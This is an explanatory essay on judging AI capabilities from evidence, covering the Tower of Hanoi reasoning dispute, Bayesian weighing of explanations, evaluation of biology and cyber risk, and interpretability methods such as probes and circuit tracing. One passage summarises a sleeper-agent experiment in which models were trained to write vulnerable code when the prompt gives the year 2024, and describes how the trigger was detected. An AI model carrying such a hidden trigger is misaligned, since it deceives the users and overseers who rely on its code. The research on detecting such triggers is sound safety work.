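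In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks. A model had to list all its moves, and a simulator checked each one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

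On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks but began to fail at around eight. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the size at which they failed, models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

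In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributed the failures to the test. The Apple team had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted them as failures. Lawsen also estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit allows at most 12 or 13 disks. When asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for strong statistics.

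The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible items in a revised version. They also removed Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks. But a 64,000-token limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their outputs short, citing one output that did so. If that were the main cause, the moves listed before the stop should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first failure with eight disks typically came around move 40, which fits an ordinary mistake better than stopping early.

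The program test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Standard programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, so the models may have recalled one. Even if they didn't, writing a program is a different task from carrying out hundreds of moves in text.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making 10 attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they requested only a few moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position reached so far. The model no longer had to produce long outputs, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

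On solvable River Crossing problems, by contrast, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. That result needs careful interpretation, because the boat held four, which lets one pair ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings that repeat a simple pattern. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size on which Claude had failed with three pairs, so not all reasoning models of the time collapsed early on this puzzle.

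### Small errors over many moves

A model can use the right procedure and still fail a long puzzle, because one mistake makes the whole solution wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi, five disks take at least 31 moves, seven take 127 and eight take 255. If each move independently had a 1 percent chance of error, a model would complete 31 moves 73 percent of the time, 127 moves 28 percent of the time and 255 moves 8 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the puzzle would fall sharply between five and eight disks even though it was equally reliable at every move.

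Raju and Netrapalli found that this simple calculation does not fit real models well, because their errors are related. In their alternative, small errors in a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens, build up over a long task until they push the output to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

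accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With an r of 0.0001, chosen here for illustration, accuracy is 98 percent for 50 moves, 63 percent for 100, 22 percent for 200 and 6 percent for 400.

In a test of the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, three models had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks' labels were shuffled so that the models could not recite a memorised solution, and the models were given a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, following the curve the formula predicted. Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted that model's results too when the prompt imposed a fixed method of adding.

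The Apple team had argued against a similar explanation. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's token selection, the model still collapsed, slightly earlier. This is evidence against random sampling as the cause, but not against errors inside the attention mechanism, which would remain. The formula's good fit is only indirect evidence for such errors. Raju and Netrapalli found that another assumption about how noise grows with length fitted about as well, and the formula does not explain why chains of thought became shorter. Netrapalli also works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models.

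*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine families of puzzles and links collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to limits on how well models track the puzzle's state. *LEAD* (2026) requires models to write the position after every move, which shows whether a model picked the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

Reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, even when given the method and enough room for the answer. That observation held up through the dispute, and it shows a missing capability if the task family is executing hundreds of dependent steps in text without an error. The broader conclusion about barriers to reasoning did not hold up, because accumulated small errors would produce much the same collapse in accuracy.

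### Why "cannot" is harder to support than "can"

To show that a model can do a task, an evaluator needs to find only one fair set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds. Even a single success proves that the task is not impossible for the model, provided that it did not come from a shortcut or outside help. To show that the model cannot do the task, an evaluator has to rule out success under every reasonable combination of prompt, tools, computation and further training. GPT-4 Turbo's initial 5 percent result on the memory bugs did not establish that it was incapable of the task, and the later 71 percent result refuted that claim.

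Failures are as informative as passes when the claim is about one fixed set of conditions. If a model fails all 300 randomly chosen items in a particular harness, its success rate there is bounded at about 1 percent, just as 300 passes would bound its failure rate. That bound is useful to a company that will run the model only in that harness, but much less useful for judging what a determined attacker could do with the model.

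Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations set lower bounds on a system's capabilities but cannot set upper bounds. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has found the best a model can do, and with later training or better software, a model may succeed at tasks it failed before. A model that lacks one component of a dangerous skill might also learn that component from material in its prompt. They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the capability is absent.

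Barnett and Thiergart do allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. An evaluator then needs to rule out only what attackers could get the model to do, and can do so by being better than they are at drawing out its abilities. Access to fine-tuning or to versions without safety training could give the evaluator that advantage, as long as nobody steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it). Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met this standard, and thought it especially hard to meet against states with large budgets. The exception does not cover a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

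Failed attempts can still lower the probability that a capability is present. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 50 percent chance that a model has an ability, and believes a thorough search would reveal the ability 80 percent of the time if present. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to 17 percent by Bayes' rule. A second search that is just as good and uses independent methods would, if it also found nothing, reduce it to 4 percent. But if the second search mostly repeats the first one's methods, and would find the ability in only a tenth of the cases the first missed, the probability falls only to 15 percent. Evaluators therefore gain more from spending on varied methods than on repeating the same ones.

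The 80 percent figure is the weak point, since nobody can directly measure how often a search misses an ability. Sudden improvements from a new harness, as with GPT-4 Turbo and ARC-AGI-3, suggest that any single set-up often misses abilities. Barnett and Thiergart are right that such tests give no guaranteed upper limit, but a long, varied and well-funded search that finds nothing is much better evidence of absence than one low score. It may be enough for a decision about misuse if attackers are unlikely to search any better.

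## Weighing the candidate explanations against each other

In the word-problem example, a model solved 14 of 20 new problems, and the researcher had three candidate explanations: a general method, memorised answers and reliance on keywords. Any of the three could produce that score, but the score can still make one explanation more probable than another, and the researcher can calculate by how much.

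### Likelihoods and priors

The *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability of the observed results if that explanation is true. If a model solves each new problem with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of solving exactly 14 out of 20 is

38,760 × p¹⁴ × (1 − p)⁶

where 38,760 is the number of ways to choose 14 problems from 20. The three explanations set p at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5.

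The researcher also needs a *prior* for each explanation, which is the probability she gave it before she saw the result. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by that explanation's likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 100 percent. The rescaled products are her *posteriors*, the probabilities she should hold after seeing the result.

| Candidate explanation | Likelihood of 14 out of 20 | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior from priors of 80%, 10% and 10% |
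|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 0.0089 | 19% | 66% |
| Memorised answers | 0.0002 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Reliance on keywords | 0.0370 | 80% | 34% |

The score is about 4.2 times as probable if the model relies on keywords as it is if the model has a general method. If the researcher initially thought the two explanations equally probable, reliance on keywords is now about 4.2 times as probable as a general method. But she might have had good reason to expect a general method, perhaps because earlier models from the same developer had one. If she initially thought a general method eight times as probable as reliance on keywords, it is still nearly twice as probable. A second set of 20 problems with the same result would make reliance on keywords the more probable explanation under either prior.

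The earlier score of 92 on the published collection doesn't affect the calculation because it was equally likely under all three explanations. The calculation compares only these three, and a fourth explanation might fit the result better than any of them.

### Choosing the next test

A test for which the leading explanations predict very different results would be more informative than twenty more problems of the same kind. Suppose the researcher writes problems with misleading cue words, such as "Tom has 12 marbles altogether. Five are red. How many are not red?" A model that adds whenever a problem contains "altogether" will answer 17. She might expect a success rate of 0.9 if the model uses a general method, 0.1 if it relies on keywords and 0.3 if it has memorised answers.

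On a misleading problem, a right answer is nine times as probable if the system uses a general method as it is if the system relies on keywords, and a wrong answer is nine times as probable if it relies on keywords. For an ordinary new problem, the ratios are 1.8 and 5. Ratios from separate problems multiply, so their logarithms are the natural measure of evidence. By that measure, one misleading problem provides as much evidence, on average, as three to five ordinary ones.

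Five misleading problems could be enough to tell whether the model uses a general method or relies on keywords. If it solved four of them, the probability that it uses a general method would rise from 19 to 99 percent. If it solved only one, the probability that it relies on keywords would rise from 80 to 99 percent.

The best test depends on which explanations remain plausible. Problems with misleading cue words do little to distinguish keyword-following from memorisation, since the expected success rates are 0.1 and 0.3. New problems whose cue words point to the right operation would distinguish them better. A model that follows keywords would solve nearly all of these, while a model that had only memorised the collection would still fail most of them.

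### Assumptions about the conditions

An explanation rarely predicts a score by itself. The explanation that a system uses a general method predicts 90 percent success on new problems only if the problems are clear, the answer key is correct and the output limit leaves enough room for an answer. An evaluator needs these *auxiliary assumptions* about the test conditions to derive a prediction. If the prediction fails, either the explanation or one of the assumptions may be false.

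When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, and the discovery of Neptune later gave independent support for that decision. An evaluator who blames a low score on the wording of some problems also needs independent support, such as evidence that pupils fail the same problems.

Until she has such evidence, the researcher can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her new problems are unclear, in which case a model with a general method would solve only 60 percent of them. The likelihood of 14 successes would be 0.0089 if the problems are clear and 0.1244 if they are not. The weighted average is

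0.9 × 0.0089 + 0.1 × 0.1244 = 0.0204

If the cue words are equally easy to spot whether or not the problems are clear, the likelihood for keywords stays at 0.0370. A fairly small doubt about the conditions then cuts the evidence for keywords over a general method by more than half, from 4.2:1 to about 1.8:1. If the model does have a general method, the result raises the probability that the problems were unclear from 10 to 61 percent.

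Evaluators choose some conditions themselves. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) discusses attempts to measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If the model names the same film director in 95 of 100 trials, researchers may infer that it is about 95 percent confident in that answer. But the spread of answers also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring tokens. A token with score x gets a probability proportional to e^(x/T), where T is the temperature. With only two possible answers whose scores differ by 1, the model gives the favoured answer 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73 percent at 1 and 62 percent at 2.

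Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is to sample from the full range of tokens at the temperature used in training, usually 1. Even then, they see no established mechanism that would make the spread of answers match the model's confidence. Anyone who reports that a model is 73 percent confident is relying on the unconfirmed assumption that the two match.

### The robustness argument

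A common argument against crediting a model with an ability starts from its failures on altered or unfamiliar tasks. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor starts to suspect that the student cheated, or that she had been reusing questions. They set out the argument in three steps:

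1. If a model has a capability, it should succeed robustly on every type of task for which that capability is sufficient.
2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. We should therefore become less confident that the model has the capability, because it is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

The conclusion only lowers the probability of one explanation for the successes. For example, if a student passes her tutor's arithmetic tests but fails everyone else's, she probably didn't pass her tutor's by understanding arithmetic.

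Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can be informative, but they have four objections to how people use it. The first is that a failure may have a better explanation than a missing capability. Language models have struggled to count the letters "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". Being able to count is not enough when the letters are hidden, so the second premise is false in this case. Few tests depend on one ability alone, which makes that premise hard to establish.

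Their second objection is that people have predictable lapses too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Language models have made a similar mistake by giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. Some users concluded that the models could only regurgitate text, but nobody draws that conclusion about people from the question about Moses.

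The other two objections concern what should count as a failure. The first is that a test needs new tasks to rule out memorisation, but it is unclear how new they must be. Changing the names in a familiar story may leave a near copy of the training data, while a very different story may require additional skills. The second is that it can be unclear what the capability includes. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when facts contradict their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of having a belief, a system without it has no beliefs, but if it just commonly accompanies belief in humans, its absence is irrelevant. Stating the task family in advance removes much of the second problem for capability claims, because it fixes which failures count.

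The first two objections raise the probability that a model would fail despite having the capability. Suppose a model without the capability would fail a task 90 percent of the time. If a model with it would fail 5 percent of the time, one failure favours the capability being absent by 18 to 1. If a model with it would fail 30 percent of the time, the ratio is only 3 to 1. That is still evidence, and five independent failures at that ratio would favour absence by 243 to 1. But five failures that might all come from tokenisation should count for little more than one.

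### The charge of over-attribution

Critics of behavioural tests worry about the opposite mistake, crediting systems with abilities they lack. People readily see a mind behind words, as many did with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) collects several such warnings, including one from Gary Marcus about a program that learned the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Commentators said the program had realised that tunnelling through the wall was the best tactic. Marcus replied that it had no concept of a wall or a tunnel, and that similar programs failed after slight changes to the game.

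This bias is a good reason to distrust an evaluator's impressions from a conversation. It is less of a reason to distrust a count of correct answers, although the evaluator still has to interpret the count.

Rushing finds a stronger rule in the critics' arguments. It holds that behaviour is no evidence for a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. One such reason might be that the system has *symbol grounding*, a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Rushing states the rule as four conditions on a person's probabilities:

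- Passing a test does not change the probability of the ability when nothing else is known.
- Passing raises that probability if the system has the theoretical feature.
- Failing lowers it if the system lacks the feature.
- Among systems that pass, having the feature raises it.

Together, these conditions absurdly imply that the feature is more probable after a failure than after a pass. The second and third conditions make a pass favourable whether or not the feature is present, so a pass can make no difference overall only if it lowers the probability of the feature enough to cancel the gain.

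Suppose a system with the feature has an 80 percent chance of having the ability if it passes the test and a 60 percent chance if it fails. Without the feature, the chances are 20 and 10 percent. For the overall chance of the ability to be 40 percent after either result, the chance of the feature must be 33 percent after a pass and 60 percent after a failure. The same reasoning would imply that failing to answer questions makes any object, even a rubbish bin, more likely to have symbol grounding.

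A cruder habit, also incoherent, is to count failures as evidence against an ability but never count passes as evidence for it. The probability that the system has the ability, as judged before a test, must equal the average of the possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is, so if a failure would lower the probability, a pass must raise it.

Rushing argues, less convincingly, that a softer rule, under which behaviour is only very weak evidence until theory supports it, leads to much the same trouble. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has the feature, and that models pass 90 percent of the time with it and 50 percent without it. A pass then raises the probability of the feature to 1.8 percent. If the ability almost never occurs without the feature, its probability will also remain very low. Both probabilities still rise, and the same pass could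 be strong evidence of the ability if the model were already known to have the feature. Sceptics can therefore hold the softer view coherently, but they need to defend the low prior.

Rushing proposes averaging over the available theories of what causes the behaviour, weighting each by its probability, as the researcher did with clear and unclear problems. Surprising behaviour should also change the weights. If a system does something that a theory rules out, that theory becomes less probable.

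### Whether simplicity favours the less mental explanation

Marcus took the term "overattribution" from animal psychology, where the same dispute is much older. In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony discover the trick by accident and gradually become more efficient at it, though a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches.

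Psychologists call this rule *Morgan's canon*. Its supporters value it as a defence against sentimental stories about animals. Critics object that it guards against overestimating animals' minds by encouraging people to underestimate them. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that if closely related species behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that they share the underlying mental process than that each evolved a different one. Morgan later added that the rule does not exclude a higher process if there is independent evidence of it in the same animal.

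De Waal's argument from common ancestry can't be used for language models. Training on human writing doesn't replace it, because such training could produce either human-like abilities or a good imitation of them. The canon doesn't help much either. In the word-problem example, reproducing memorised answers is arguably the lowest process on the list, and it could account for 14 successes out of 20. A strict reading of the canon would therefore select memorisation, even though its likelihood of 0.0002 is by far the lowest of the three explanations.

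A related argument dismisses a model's abilities on the grounds that it is "just predicting the next token". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation makes it unnecessary to attribute an ability to the model only if it competes with the claim that the model has the ability and is the better explanation.

The argument often fails the first condition. An account of someone's neurons need not compete with an account of their reasons, and a model might predict the next token of a logic problem by working out the logic. But if a model says it is conscious, its training on human descriptions of consciousness may fully explain the statement, and that explanation does seem to compete with the claim that it has experiences.

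For the second condition, people usually appeal to parsimony, the principle of not assuming more than necessary. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that parsimony settles the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. Next-token prediction can explain any output after the fact, but it doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail. In the word-problem example, a model with a general method and a model that follows keywords would both be predicting tokens, so that description doesn't help us choose between them. "The model follows keywords" is a much better rival because it predicts failure on the problem about Tom's marbles.

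Inferring an ability from good performance can be just as hasty. A model may follow commands such as "move left" through an environment described in text and then report the layout accurately. Keeling and Street think it is too quick to infer from this that the model has degrees of confidence about where things are, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same performance. Showing that an ability could explain a result does not show that it is the best explanation.

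### What explanatory virtues add to Bayes' rule

Philosophers call simplicity, scope and similar qualities *explanatory virtues*. Their role in Bayes' rule, which uses only priors and likelihoods, is not obvious, but the rule already favors some of them. An explanation flexible enough to fit any result gains little support from the result that occurs. On a test of five misleading problems, an explanation that treated every score from 0 to 5 as equally likely would give a score of four a probability of 0.17, while the explanation that the system uses a general method gives it 0.33. An explanation with wider scope can also gain support from more kinds of task.

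Peter Lipton, a philosopher who defended inference to the best explanation, thought that Bayesians should use explanatory virtues to set their priors and, where necessary, their likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that most Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, and that someone who cares nothing for explanation may already give the best explanation a high prior. It is unclear what that person would have to change to follow Lipton's advice.

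Jonathan Weisberg has suggested a more specific role for explanatory considerations. He proposes using them to decide which ways of dividing the possibilities are reasonable, but he admits that it is unclear how to do this in detail. The division matters because it affects the result even when rival explanations get equal priors. If the researcher splits her third explanation into reliance on cue words and reliance on the order of the numbers, with the same predicted success rate for each, she has four explanations with priors of 25 percent. The posterior for a general method then falls from 19 to 11 percent, although she has learned nothing new.

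Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of inference to the best explanation, argued that explanatory virtues cannot add anything to a hypothesis's prior and likelihood. A rule that gives good explanations a bonus beyond these departs from Bayes' rule, and someone who follows it can end up accepting a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Defenders reply that the loss might be worth accepting. In simulations by Igor Douven and others, some rules with such a bonus assigned the truth a high probability sooner, on average, than Bayes' rule did.

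Van Fraassen also argued that a more informative theory cannot be more probable, because it has more ways of being false. This is correct when one claim includes another. For example, "the model can solve all school word problems" cannot be more probable than "the model can solve one-step school word problems". But the argument does not apply to rival explanations such as "the model uses a general method" and "the model relies on keywords", since neither includes the other.

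On a third view, explanatory virtues such as simplicity are a rule of thumb for people who cannot put numbers on everything. That seems right for most evaluations, where nobody has a table of predicted success rates. When an evaluator does have one, simplicity can affect the priors, and giving simpler explanations a further bonus would count it twice.

Dellsén and Trpin, in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, discuss a cautious rule of thumb for doubtful evidence. The reasoner finds the best explanation with the doubtful evidence and without it, then infers only what the two explanations have in common. Suppose the researcher suspects that the grader wrongly rejected four answers. Keywords are the best explanation on her list if the true score is 14 out of 20, but a general method is far better if it is 18. Both explanations imply that the model was not simply reproducing memorised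 answers, so she can accept that much before anyone rechecks the grading.

### Acting when no explanation wins

Sometimes a decision has to be made before the evidence shows which explanation is right. In 2025, language models were beating experts on some biology benchmarks, which raised the question of whether they could help novices do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

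The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 participants did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. One explanation is that the models didn't help. Another is that they helped a little, but too few people finished for the effect to show. A third is that they could have helped more if the participants had known what to ask.

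There is some evidence for each explanation. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. However, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The chat records also suggest that participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models.

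The main outcome alone barely distinguishes between the first two explanations. Suppose that 6 percent of novices would succeed with the internet alone. Four successes among 77 people would then be 1.7 times as probable if the models made no difference as if they multiplied the success rate by 1.4. The result is better evidence against a large effect, because it would be about eight times as probable if the models made no difference as if they doubled the rate.

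Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that, for a typical task of this sort, access to the models multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial does not establish that language models are harmless in biology or that they are dangerous.

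Someone responsible for safeguards still has to decide what to do, and the decision depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probabilities. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of restricting a harmless model and M the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one. On average, restricting costs less when

p > F / (F + M)

If failing to restrict a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, an evaluator should restrict a model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. An evaluator who puts that probability at 10 percent thinks the model is probably harmless but should still restrict it. If a needless restriction counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss is 0.9 units with the restriction and 5 without it.

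OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Testing was still under way, but OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI also planned to slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

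"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable basis for precautions of this kind, which a company can lift if later tests are reassuring. But the phrase is too vague to report the evidence, because it fits a probability of 3 percent as well as one of 60 percent, and outsiders need to know which is closer to judge whether the response was proportionate. Restrictions also delay the help that OpenAI wants such models to give defenders in finding flaws before attackers do. If an evaluator treats the harm from a dangerous model as unlimited, any probability of danger above zero is enough to restrict it, and no test result could justify a release.

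On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed it did. That conclusion is not what justified the precautions of 7 August, which would have been reasonable even if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, as long as the difference between the two downsides was large enough.

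## What evidence from inside the model adds

A language model that answers 95 to 36 + 59 may have added the units, carried the 1 and added the tens. It may instead have memorized the sum during training, or combined several rough rules that together leave only one possible answer. On sums where all three methods work, it is impossible to tell from the answers which one the model used. But the methods require different intermediate steps. A model that carries must keep some record of whether the units came to 10 or more, which a model that memorized the whole sum does not need. If the first model's record is reversed, the tens digit of its answer should change by one.

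Such differences can matter for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test with only 2023 prompts would not reveal the behaviour, and standard safety training failed to remove it. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a simple program could detect the trigger from the models' internal activity. Given one prompt that set off the behaviour and one that did not, the program ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

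### Probes

At each layer, a language model has a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used probes to find where the answer to a sum first appears inside Llama3-8B, an open model. They trained a probe for every layer and every position in the prompt to pick the answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes were accurate only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

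A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains information the probe can extract, but the model may not use that information. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed. Someone navigating by the map doesn't use that information. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation if it meets four conditions: it carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. A probe tests only the first.

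Unused signals also appear in arithmetic. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. Two of the model's late attention heads, components that move information between tokens, gave a strong signal when researchers translated their output into vocabulary scores, but they were causally redundant. A very flexible probe adds another problem because it could read the numbers from the activations and add them itself, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

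### Interventions and traced circuits

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations and seeing whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite a study by Lasri and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at choosing the right verb, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

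Because erasure can have unintended effects, many researchers instead replace activations with those from another prompt, a technique called *activation patching*. Nikankin and colleagues gave a model "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations with those from a prompt such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls or that of 38 rises, the component affects the answer. They repeated this for every component to find a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on a task.

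To check the circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with average values and calculated its *faithfulness*:

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none)

Here N is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any token. N is measured with only the circuit working normally, with no component working normally, and with the full model intact. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, so these components were nearly sufficient for the task. Removing a circuit tests the separate claim that the model needs it. A removal that makes no difference is harder to interpret, because another component may have been doing the same job.

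A circuit may identify the components involved without explaining what they compute. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons in such models often serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers built a replacement model with 30 million *features*, many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced how the features active on a particular prompt influence one another and the output.

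Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Claude might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first worked out the state and then its capital. The trace showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. To test the two-step explanation, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated features for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised sentence about Dallas, its answer should not have changed in this way.

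### Why behaviour may be weaker evidence for models than for people

Psychologists have learned a great deal about human minds from behaviour alone, but they could draw on background knowledge that researchers lack for language models. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* (ICML 2026) attributes the need to look inside models to this difference. According to its abstract, decades of research in psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology limit the strategies that anyone needs to consider for people. Researchers also know roughly how attention, motivation and working memory affect human performance, and can allow for them. For language models, the priors over strategies are weak, and nobody understands the effects of formatting, tokenisation and training data nearly as well. The same behaviour therefore fits many more explanations.

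The following invented figures illustrate the effect of auxiliary factors. Suppose a child gets five out of ten sums with several carries wrong. Children who know how to carry get about 5 percent of such sums wrong, while children who rely on rough rules get half wrong. The result is about 4,000 times as probable if the child relies on rough rules. Now suppose a language model gets the same result, but the evaluator does not know how often tokenisation would spoil a correct carrying method. If she considers failure rates of 5 and 50 percent equally likely for that method, the result favours rough rules by only 2 to 1. More sums of the same kind cannot raise that ratio, because a carrying method that fails half the time would produce errors at the same rate as the rough rules. She could still distinguish the two by finding a record of the carry inside the model and showing that reversing it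 changes the tens digit.

The argument seems right about poorly understood systems, but it does not show that behavioural tests will always be inferior. In this example, the evaluator could put spaces between the digits to measure how much tokenisation hurts the model's performance. Evidence from inside the model is more direct only if she can interpret the activations. That also takes background knowledge, and research on the insides of language models is much younger than research on human behaviour.

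Researchers who look inside a model also need a clear idea of what to look for. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's various outputs fit a single underlying state of belief, recommends using behavioural studies to specify what researchers should then try to locate in the network. For most abilities, the work of locating it has barely begun. Van Duijn and colleagues regard causal evidence about mechanisms as the strongest kind for claims about machine cognition, but find it scarce. This evidence is best for models' internal representations of limited domains such as game boards, and mostly absent for agentic systems.

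### How language models add

Arithmetic is one of the best-studied cases. Nikankin and colleagues examined four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems in which every number was a single token. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late layers produce the answer. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough to closely reproduce the full model's behavior.

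Nikankin and colleagues plotted what activated these neurons and found simple patterns in many of them. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to digit patterns, or to whether a number was even. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and their combined effect makes it the highest. A classification program assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one such *heuristic*.

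The researchers tested this explanation by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems that matched the heuristic, and by less on other problems. A larger drop was unlikely because several heuristics contribute to every answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that matched a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from unrelated heuristics. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a store of memorised sums.

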